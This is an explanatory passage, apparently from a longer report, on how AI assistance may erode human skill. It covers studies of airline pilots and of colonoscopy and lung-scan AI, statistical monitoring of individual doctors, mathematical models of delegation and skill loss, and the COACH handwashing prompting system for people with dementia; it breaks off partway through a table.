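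Such limits do little to detect skill loss caused by automation. The pilots in the 747 study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none had kept up their radio navigation by practising without the flight computer. Airline pilots also have regular training and tests in simulators, but these may not cover the right skills. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in this training, but they handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

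Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, without setting a fixed quota. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice with the basic instruments and, above all, more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, which pilots could do in flight, in airline training or on a computer-based simulator. For long-haul crews, *Flying the Needles* recommends extra training in manual flying or more frequent moves between long-haul and short-haul work. Such moves would give pilots more landings without requiring them to switch off the automation on a long flight.

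## AI in colonoscopy and the skill of experienced doctors

The 747 study had no earlier results for its pilots, but clinics routinely count what doctors find during colonoscopies, and several research teams have compared the figures from before and after clinics introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the large bowel and then withdraws it slowly, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them.

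### What the AI shows and what clinics count

The AI analyses the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. It takes over part of one stage of the task, analysing information. The doctor still has to steer the camera and look behind the folds of the bowel, because the AI can only mark polyps that come into view. The doctor also has to decide whether a marked spot is really a polyp and, if so, remove it.

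The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has a rate of 30%, however many each patient had. The rate matters because missed adenomas can become cancers. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a review, cites a large study in which each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between colonoscopies.

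AI generally improves detection while it is on, at least in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it. This result doesn't show how well doctors who have become used to the AI perform when it is off.

### A fall in unassisted detection in Poland

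Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the AI.

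The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and in unassisted procedures the doctors found six cancers before they started using AI and eight afterwards.

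Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their result also casts doubt on the earlier trials. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the unassisted group in a trial will underperform and the AI will look better than it is. In the Polish data, the AI seems to add about three points compared with unassisted colonoscopies from the same months, but detection with the AI was about three points lower than in the months before it was introduced.

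### Patients, attention or skill

That last comparison also points to a simpler explanation, that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Deskilling could explain why detection fell when the AI was off, but it less easily explains why detection with the AI on was no better than before, unless the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

The mix of patients did change after the AI arrived. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Total workload probably rose by less, since these patients partly replaced screening patients, but the pace of work may have changed too. The later unassisted group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, and included more men, which would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues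 adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower than before the AI arrived. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

Other explanations are harder to check. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second in winter. Zhou points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

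Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They knew when the AI was off, and they may have searched less carefully out of habit or because they had come to expect the AI to mark polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI, and a study of mammograms in which doctors detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support.

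The timing fits a change in attention better than a loss of skill. The doctors had used the AI for only about three months and still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, so they had plenty of practice. The remedy depends on the cause, since a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs training.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer the more favourable interpretation that doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could be a sensible way to divide the work, as long as the doctors can still cope when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors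 described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for much longer. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from the rooms without it. Doctors worked in both kinds of room, so the study could track their unassisted performance throughout.

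The doctors' performance without the AI did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved, and the others showed no significant change. The stronger doctors may have learned from the AI's boxes what they had been overlooking. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so three more years of experience could also explain the improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI were among the researchers.

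In a letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while patients became less safe.

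In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers were small, with 16 cancers in the AI group and 31 in the other. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would probably have seen them with or without the AI's box. Okumura and colleagues therefore think the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching missed.

The percentages in this dispute exaggerate the difference between the groups. The reply gives cancer rates of 0.7% and 1.8%, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients is only 1.3%. The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and the AI group had many more small ones. The two groups had similar numbers of adenomas with severely abnormal cells, 72 with AI and 79 without. The difference in cancers, 16 with AI and 31 without, is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of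 the time. Still, it seems more likely that the patients differed than that the AI's on-screen boxes made doctors overlook large tumours.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also senior author on the Polish study. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a result clinics can record without waiting for a laboratory to identify the tissue.

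| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their rate was higher after the AI was gone than before they had it, largely because the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, this increase almost disappeared. These doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

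Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the AI mainly changes how carefully doctors search, its effect could fade once they know it won't be marking polyps for them. The Norwegian measure would also have missed any decline in finding polyps under 5 mm.

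### Reading old lung scans again

A study of lung scans found the largest change in the detection of small growths. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* describes three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, which are small spots on the lung that are occasionally cancerous. The researchers had each radiologist reread, without AI, the scans they had read before ever using it, 980 in total across the three. They repeated this after the radiologists had worked without AI for three months.

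The radiologists had originally reported at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans. Immediately after they stopped using AI, they reported one in 26.5%, and three months later in 43.2%. The scans were the same each time, so the fall cannot be due to a change in patients, which might explain the fall in Poland. Most of the difference came from nodules no larger than 5 mm.

However, the researchers had no independent record of which nodules were real. The radiologists may have missed nodules in the second reading or decided that tiny ones were not worth reporting. The first reading was also part of a patient's care, while the later ones were for research. By the third, the radiologists might have remembered some scans or guessed the study's purpose. But the rapid recovery, like the Norwegian result, suggests that any harm from using AI may be temporary.

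*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The lung study is arguably a second. The two studies make it plausible that doctors do worse for a while when a familiar tool is missing, but neither establishes that experienced doctors lose a skill.

### Why better results with AI do not settle the matter

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) is the largest study of AI in colonoscopy, covering more than 334,000 procedures in American hospitals for military veterans. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 randomly selected facilities received AI devices, while 97 others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that received the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1%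 at the others.

This weakens the suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues that the AI's benefit comes from making the comparison group worse. The control facilities didn't have the devices, so their doctors' skill could not have been harmed by them, and the equipped facilities still improved by about five points more. Dominitz had expected weaker doctors to benefit most, but he told GI & Hepatology News that detection rose by a similar amount among all doctors (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*).

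The study cannot show what happened to unassisted performance, because the researchers had no record of whether a doctor used the AI in a given procedure. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Suppose doctors used the AI in 85% of all procedures, and found adenomas in 57% of procedures with it and 43% of those without it. The overall rate would still be 54.9%, even though unassisted detection had fallen by almost eight points. These figures are invented, but the published results do not rule them out.

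Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe the effect on doctors' skills as undetermined. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will make it harder to find doctors there who have never used them. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* cites an editorial that warned that trainees in particular might come to depend on the AI, and that this could hide a lack of skill until the AI is taken away.

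### Monitoring one doctor

All these studies compare groups, but an assistant that adjusts its help must detect whether a particular doctor's performance has changed. Hospitals already monitor surgeons this way with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. It keeps a running total of evidence that performance has changed and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend updating the chart after every case, because a hospital that analyses its results in batches may notice a decline late.

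For a doctor whose unassisted detection rate used to be 28.4%, the chart could test for a fall to 22.4%. A colonoscopy in which the doctor finds no adenoma is slightly more likely if the rate has fallen (77.6% against 71.6%). One in which the doctor finds an adenoma is more likely if it hasn't. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the standard formula, which takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

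- no adenoma found: ln(0.776 / 0.716) = +0.080
- adenoma found: ln(0.224 / 0.284) = −0.237

The logarithms let the chart add up the evidence from one patient to the next. If the total would fall below zero, the chart sets it to zero. The chart might begin like this.

| Unassisted colonoscopy | Adenoma found? | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | No | +0.08 | 0.16 |
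| 3 | Yes | −0.24 | 0 |
| 4 | No | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | No | +0.08 | 0.16 |
| 6 | No | +0.08 | 0.24 |
| 7 | No | +0.08 | 0.32 |
| 8 | Yes | −0.24 | 0.08 |

Resetting the total to zero keeps a doctor's past good results from delaying the alarm. In standard knowledge tracing, years of right answers can hide a later decline.

A threshold of 3 is fairly demanding, because the total reaches it only when the results since the last zero are about 20 times as likely if the rate has fallen as if it hasn't. If the doctor's rate has dropped to 22.4%, then in 1,000 colonoscopies the 776 without an adenoma would add about 62.4 to the total and the 224 with one would subtract about 53.2. At that net gain of about 9.3, the total would take roughly 320 unassisted procedures to reach 3. The resets shorten the average wait to about 235, because they keep lucky runs from pushing the total below zero. A doctor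 whose skill had not changed would set off a false alarm about once in 1,900 procedures.

The Polish doctors averaged only 34 unassisted colonoscopies each after AI was introduced. At the earlier detection rate, a doctor would find adenomas in about ten of 34 patients, and at the later rate in about eight. Chance could easily produce that difference, since a doctor whose skill had not declined would still find adenomas in seven or fewer patients about one time in five.

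Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 1, the alarm would sound after an average of about 50 procedures if the doctor's performance had declined, but a false alarm would sound after an average of about 100 if it had not. Larger changes are much easier to detect. If the rate had halved to 14.2%, a chart designed to detect a drop of that size would reach even a threshold of 3 in about 50 procedures.

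These calculations assume that the clinic knows the doctor's original rate exactly and that the patients stay the same. But the Polish data include an average of only 42 colonoscopies per doctor from before the AI arrived, so a rate of 28.4% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. In the Norwegian trial, one experienced doctor found polyps in 36.1% of 216 patients before using AI and 28.5% of 260 patients afterwards. That fall is larger than the average fall among the Polish doctors, but still within the range of chance by the usual standard.

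A change in patients can also look like a change in skill. In the Polish study's colonoscopies without AI, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger patients, so a doctor who started seeing more patients under 60 would seem to get worse. Risk-adjusted charts correct for this by using a different expected detection rate for each patient. Finding no adenomas in a 70-year-old man counts as stronger evidence of a decline than finding none in a 40-year-old woman.

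### Adjusting the help for one doctor

An assistant therefore shouldn't adjust its help to an individual doctor based on a few months of detection rates, because it would mostly be responding to luck. A department can learn more quickly by combining its doctors' results. The four Polish centres had 648 unassisted procedures between them after the AI arrived, about twice the 320 needed. But combined results can't show which doctors have declined, and four of the Polish doctors improved.

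The practical alternative is to give everyone regular work without the AI before anyone shows a decline. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Like the scheduled periods of manual control in the cockpit experiments, this practice doesn't depend on accurately diagnosing a decline in skill. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori says, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." Nobody has yet shown that scheduled practice works, or how much of it doctors need.

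Practice without AI also puts patients at risk. If switching the AI off lowers detection by about five points, as the American study suggests, then 320 unassisted procedures would leave about 16 more patients with undetected adenomas. Ellen's assistant could check her memory for due dates and still pay the bill on time. A colonoscopy AI could similarly wait a few seconds before drawing a box and record whether the doctor had already reacted. But a doctor who knows the box is coming may search less carefully, so this would not fully measure unassisted performance.

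Testing doctors on recorded video would avoid the risk to patients. Suppose the share of polyps a doctor spots in a set of test clips falls from 90% to 80%. By the same calculation as before, about 70 clips would be enough to reach a threshold of 3, because every clip contains a polyp and the test doesn't depend on which patients happen to come in. A doctor could watch that many in an afternoon. But the test leaves out handling the camera, and people tend to concentrate when they know they are being tested. It could therefore detect a loss of the ability to recognise polyps but might miss a habit of searching carelessly at work.

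An occasional test with video clips, alongside a chart of results from unassisted procedures, would help to show why a doctor is finding few adenomas. If the doctor does well on the clips but finds few adenomas at work, the likely problem is attention, technique or a change in patients. If the doctor does badly on both, a few weeks of practice without AI and a second test would show whether the skill returns. A doctor who does not improve may need an eye test or a medical examination. More help from the AI might protect patients in the meantime, but it would also make any further decline harder to see.

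## A mathematical model of delegation and skill loss

In the colonoscopy studies, the clinics decided when the AI was on. Most people who use an assistant decide for themselves how much work to give it, and they are likely to give it more if it does the work better than they do. If they then lose skill through lack of practice, the assistant looks even better by comparison. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model this loop mathematically. They have not fitted the model to human data, so it can show what follows from a few simple assumptions but not what happens to real people.

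### Practice, decay and delegation

The model describes one person who does many similar tasks. Skill is the expected quality of the work they do alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Delegation is the share of the tasks they give to the AI.

In the model, people gain skill by practicing and lose it by delegating tasks to AI. They gain skill fastest when they do most of the tasks themselves and still have a lot to learn, and lose it fastest when they delegate a lot and have a lot of skill to lose. They delegate more if the AI's work is better than their own, and less if it is worse. Skill and delegation are each measured from 0 to 1, and both change slowly near those limits, which keeps them within that range.

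With *p* for delegation, the two equations are:

- rate of change of skill = skill × (1 − skill) × [(1 − *p*) × (1 − skill) − Δ × *p* × skill]
- rate of change of *p* = κ × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [(1 − skill)² − (1 − AI skill)²]

Δ sets how strongly delegation erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it, and κ sets how quickly people change their habits. The squared terms are error scores, which measure how far the work falls short of perfect. A person with a skill of 0.4 has an error score of 0.36, and an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an error score of 0.25.

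Suppose first that delegation never changes, perhaps because an employer has set a quota. Skill then stops changing when practice and decay balance:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − skill) = Δ × *p* × skill

Collecting the terms that contain skill gives:

skill = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

If Δ is 2, a person who never delegates ends up with a skill of 1, someone who delegates a third of the tasks ends up at 0.5, and someone who delegates half ends up at about 0.33. A beginner and an expert who delegate the same share of tasks eventually reach the same skill level.

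### When delegation responds to performance

When people can adjust how much they delegate, the outcome depends on where they start. Two invented trainee bookkeepers, Ana and Ben, each have a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. Ana starts by delegating 20% of her work and Ben 30%. The table shows numerical solutions of the equations with Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the values Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations. The units of time are arbitrary.

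| Time | Ana's delegation | Ana's skill | Ben's delegation | Ben's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.58 | 65% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.76 | over 99% | 0.11 |

At first, both trainees improve and both delegate more, because the AI is better than they are. Ana practises enough to overtake it, which gives her a reason to delegate less. Ben never catches up with the AI, so he keeps delegating more and practising less, and his skill declines after peaking at about 0.43. In the long run, Ana approaches perfect skill and zero delegation, while Ben approaches zero skill and full delegation. If they had kept their delegation fixed at 20% and 30%, their skill levels would have ended much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.54.

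Huang and Vishnoi prove that these are the only two stable outcomes, and that a single boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. The boundary passes through a saddle point, where skill and delegation stay constant but almost any small change sends the person towards one outcome or the other. Here the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and delegation of one third. At that skill the person is exactly as good as the AI, so delegation stays the same, and delegation of one third keeps skill at 0.5.

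The boundary rises with skill. It is about 24% delegation for someone with a skill of 0.4, like Ana and Ben, according to Huang and Vishnoi's approximate formula. Beginners can therefore get stuck after fairly little delegation. Experts can delegate more before this happens, but they too would eventually lose their skill if they delegated heavily enough.

### Better AI and misleading early gains

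A better AI makes it easier to end up like Ben, because people have to become more skilled before they have a reason to delegate less. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the saddle point would move to a skill of 0.8 and delegation of only 11%. The boundary is no higher at lower skill levels, so Ana's 20% would be too much, and she would end up with almost no skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that raising the AI's skill never moves the boundary up, and that for any starting point there is some level of AI skill above which the person ends up worse off.

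Meanwhile, the results can look good. On the first day, Ben's average error score is 0.33 with the AI and would be 0.36 if he did everything himself. But without the AI he would have practised more. A trainee who started at a skill of 0.4 and never used the AI would match an AI with a skill of 0.5 after 0.7 units of time, and any advantage from delegating must have ended by then. The advantage could last up to 5.1 units with an AI at 0.8, and up to 10.9 with one at 0.9. A company that compared trainees with and without the AI only while the advantage lasted might conclude that the AI was a success.

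After ten units of time, even Ana's skill is lower, at 0.76, than the 0.89 of a trainee who never used the AI. She eventually catches up, but Ben stays at the AI's level, with an error score of 0.25.

This comparison depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises enough becomes perfect, while the AI never does. For many tasks, the AI may already be better than the person could ever become. Delegating those tasks might still destroy the person's skill, but it would not make the finished work worse.

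### Changing the outcome

Huang and Vishnoi analyse three ways of moving the boundary so that more people keep their skill. One is to make people respond more strongly when their own work is better than the AI's. This helps people stop relying on the AI only if they are already better than it or become better, so it would not help Ben, whose work is never better than the AI's.

Another is to add a penalty for delegating, which could represent a training goal or extra effort required before the AI will do the task. Adding 0.11 to the AI's error score of 0.25 would make it only as attractive as an AI with a skill of 0.4. The saddle point would then be at a skill of 0.4 and delegation of 43%, so Ben, who starts at 30% delegation, would keep his skill.

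Teachers could also penalise AI work they detect. In the model, detected work gets an error score of 0.5 instead of 0.25, so a 44% chance of detection would have the same effect on Ben as the cost of 0.11. But real detectors make mistakes, and most adults have no teacher checking how they did their work.

The comparison with fixed delegation points to a simpler safeguard, keeping some tasks for the person however well the AI is doing. The timing of practice also matters, because a few weeks of it before Ben gets the AI could put him on Ana's side of the boundary, but the same amount might not be enough once he depends on the AI.

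### How far to trust the model

In the main version of the model, someone who delegates everything eventually loses all their skill. This overstates the loss for some skills, since the airline pilots in the 747 study could still fly by hand after years of automation. Huang and Vishnoi also give a version in which skill falls to a minimum above zero, and that version still has two stable outcomes.

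The model also leaves out the effect of past skill on relearning. If Ben stopped using the AI at time 10, he would improve exactly as fast as a beginner with a skill of 0.11, and would need about three units of practice to get back to 0.5. A real person might need less, since relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. The model does not cover cognitive decline either, because it assumes that anyone who stops delegating recovers completely.

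In the main version of the model, Ben also learns nothing from the AI's work. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, cite preliminary evidence that people can do better on their own later if they use AI for feedback or treat its output as an example to imitate. When Huang and Vishnoi add this kind of learning to the model, a person who delegates everything still ends up with some skill. Ben's skill would end up at about 0.17 if people learn from the AI half as strongly as delegation erodes their skill. However much he learned this way, his skill would stay below the AI's 0.5.

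Other extensions cover the AI's quality and how people judge it:

- **Uneven AI:** An AI that does half the tasks perfectly and fails completely at the rest has the same effect as a steady AI with a skill of 0.29.
- **Misjudged AI:** People who overestimate the AI are more likely to lose their skill, and people who underestimate it are less likely to.
- **Improving AI:** Someone who would have kept their skill with today's AI may lose it as the AI gets better.
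- **AI that depends on its user:** If skilled people get better work out of the AI, beginners have less reason to delegate, but experts may have more.

The two outcomes also appeared in versions with several skills, a different error score, or random variation in how people judge results. But Huang and Vishnoi proved their main results only for the basic model and checked many of the extensions by simulation. Every version also assumes that people choose at random which tasks to delegate. Real people are more likely to delegate tasks they dislike or the AI does well, so they may lose one part of a skill while keeping the rest in practice.

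The lack of data is a bigger problem. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate Δ and κ from records of delegation and performance, but their only example uses four periods of invented data. They note that the tasks people choose to do themselves may misrepresent their skill, so researchers would need to randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI. Most long-running services lack such unassisted checks. Finding that early delegation has no effect on later skill among people who started with equal ability would undermine the model.

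*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) did use human data for a similar model. Park and colleagues estimated rates of skill loss from published results in four fields, including the Turkish school trial and the Polish colonoscopy study. But they derived each rate from a single result, so the model was bound to match that result, which they acknowledge does not test the model. Some of the inputs are also doubtful, since the Turkish students were learning new material and had no existing skill to lose.

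### Foresight and other people

Ana and Ben respond only to current results. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) modelled a decision-maker who also takes the loss of skill into account. They found that even such a decision-maker can rationally adopt AI that makes a worker less productive in the long run. A manager who cares mostly about the next few years may accept the later loss in return for higher output now.

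In the model that *The Capability Transfer* (2026) restates, part of the AI's value depends on the worker's own judgement. Suppose a worker produces 100 units alone and 105 after giving half the work to an AI. If their skill then halves, they do worse on their own share of the work and get less out of the AI. With one plausible set of numbers, output falls to about 68. This need not happen with every tool. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), productivity falls only if the loss from deskilling is greater than what the AI adds, which cannot happen when skills hardly fade.

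Colleagues can also influence how much people delegate. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy more successful peers. If expert work is worth 1, a population of experts switches to AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone depends on AI, they return to working without it only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the second threshold to 0.49, while changing the speed of skill loss affects neither threshold. This suggests that retraining is the best way to keep a return to unassisted work possible. Like Huang and Vishnoi, Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the exact numbers mean little.

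### Does it matter if people can't manage alone?

In all these models, lost skill is a problem, but if the AI is always available, Ben may never need to do the accounts himself. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about AI use, notes that people have long delegated thinking to notes, calculators and maps, usually with good results. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that external tools can be part of a person's mind, and *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark has since applied this idea to generative AI. On that view, testing Ben without his AI is a little like testing him without his glasses, and his performance with the AI is what counts.

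Delegation also frees time for other work, and the damage may be limited. Cash and colleagues expect people who fully delegate a skill to lose it, but think basic abilities such as working memory and attention may hold up better. Training on one mental task rarely improves these abilities in general, so giving up one task may not weaken them much either. They caution that nobody knows the effect of delegating for decades or from early childhood.

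One reply is that tools fail. How much this matters depends on how often they fail and what happens when they do. Suppose Ellen's assistant is unavailable 1% of the time, and her chance of paying a bill on her own has dropped from 80% to 50%. With 120 bills a year, she would miss about one extra bill every three years because of the lost skill, which is too few to justify practising every month. For a pilot, though, a single failure could be fatal. These averages also understate the harm of a long outage, especially if everyone who might have stepped in relied on the same tool.

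As an AI becomes more reliable, people need their own skill less often, but they also get fewer chances to practise. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes this problem in a model of how firms invest in their workers' skills. Park and colleagues' simulations suggest that regular AI failures would leave people with 2.7 times as much skill. A planned day without AI would be a safer way to get the same practice.

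People may also need skill to notice when the AI is wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who fall out of practice may lose the ability both to do work and to judge it. Someone who misses the AI's mistakes will tend to overestimate it, which in Huang and Vishnoi's model leads to still more delegation. This reply is harder to answer than the one about outages because it applies even if the tool never goes down.

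The direct evidence is still thin. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90% to 73%. Confidence in checking answers fell too. But the survey didn't measure ability, and some people may have become more realistic about their own. Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. Ben could confirm that two accounts balance without being able to prepare them, but he might not notice that the AI had put a payment in the wrong category.

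A skill can matter to the person who has it even if nobody needs it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) treat deskilling as a threat to people's welfare as well as their work, and say that AI safety research has neglected it. Their keyword search of leading AI conferences found no papers on deskilling. Ellen might want to keep managing her own money because it makes her feel independent, so an assistant should ask her which skills she wants to keep.

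### Delegating on purpose

Some researchers defend lasting reliance on AI if people choose it carefully. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes that medical trainees decide task by task how to use AI. They can let it do work they know nothing about, use it for support while they keep control of the reasoning, or combine it with expertise they already have. Under this proposal, they would learn some tasks only from human experts, such as those that call for ethical judgement.

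Tsim and colleagues expect trainees to need two kinds of development. In one, as in most tutoring, an expert's help fades as the trainee improves. In the other, the AI's help stays, and trainees show their growing independence by using it more deliberately. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, delegation always takes away practice, but someone who thinks through a diagnosis before consulting an AI may get both the practice and the help.

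The proposal is untested, and it relies on trainees knowing what they can do. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated their performance with simulated patients. Such students will probably also misjudge which tasks they can safely hand over. A supervisor could help by testing them without AI first and repeating the test after a few months.

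## Prompting systems and wheelchairs for people with dementia

Huang and Vishnoi's model does not cover people with dementia, who usually need more help as the years pass. An assistant has to provide that help without taking over what they can still do. A research team in Toronto worked on this problem through several versions of a system that guides people through washing their hands. Handwashing is fairly safe, but people with dementia often have trouble starting it or remembering the next step. A caregiver normally stands by and talks them through it, which tires the caregiver and can leave the person with dementia feeling angry or helpless.

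### From camera to prompt

*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes COACH, a system made up of a camera above the sink, a computer, speakers and a screen. The user doesn't wear a sensor or press any buttons, since many people with dementia could not manage that reliably.

The software tracks each hand and the towel by following a cluster of five small patches of colour. The patches can shift relative to one another, so the software can usually follow a hand that changes shape or is partly hidden. It then works out whether the hands are at the soap, the taps, the water or the towel, and estimates which step the person has reached.

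This estimate is uncertain, because a person can have their hands at the taps without the water running. It also depends on whether the system has just given a prompt. If the person's hands leave the taps without a prompt, the water is probably on, but if they leave just after a prompt to use the soap, the person may have followed the instruction before turning the water on.

COACH also estimates three things that a camera can't see:

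- **Dementia level:** how independently the person can wash their hands, which the model treats as fixed for the whole trial.
- **Responsiveness:** which kinds of prompt the person responds to, which can change from day to day.
- **Awareness:** whether the person knows what they are doing, which can change during a single wash.

It can then wait, call a caregiver or give one of three prompts. These are a short spoken instruction, a more detailed one, and a detailed one with a video demonstration.

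### Choosing when to speak

The system makes these choices using a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the system cannot directly observe the true state, such as whether the person is confused, and has to infer it from signs. It assigns a probability to each possible state and updates the probabilities after each observation, much as knowledge tracing does after each answer. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

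*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) gives the rewards for an earlier version. Finishing the wash added 300 points and each new step added 3, while a prompt subtracted 4, 5 or 7 points, depending on how detailed it was. The later version subtracts more for a prompt if the person is aware of what they are doing, and subtracts extra points for a second prompt in a row.

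Suppose Arthur, an invented user, has soapy hands and needs to rinse them. All the numbers in this example are invented except the prompt penalties of 4 and 7. If Arthur knows what he is doing, he has a 90% chance of rinsing his hands soon, with or without a prompt. If he has lost his place, his chance is 10% if the system waits, 50% with a short prompt and 70% with a detailed one. A caregiver always succeeds. Rinsing earns 20 points, and calling the caregiver loses 15.

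At first, the system estimates a 30% chance that Arthur is lost. He then stands still for ten seconds, which he would do 80% of the time if he were lost and 20% if he weren't. Out of 100 situations with that 30% starting chance, he would be lost and standing still in 24, and standing still but not lost in 14. The chance that he is lost rises to 24/38, or 63%. If he then ignores a short prompt, the chance rises to 90%.

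| Action | Expected points if 30% likely to be lost | If 63% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | **13.2** | 7.9 | 3.7 |
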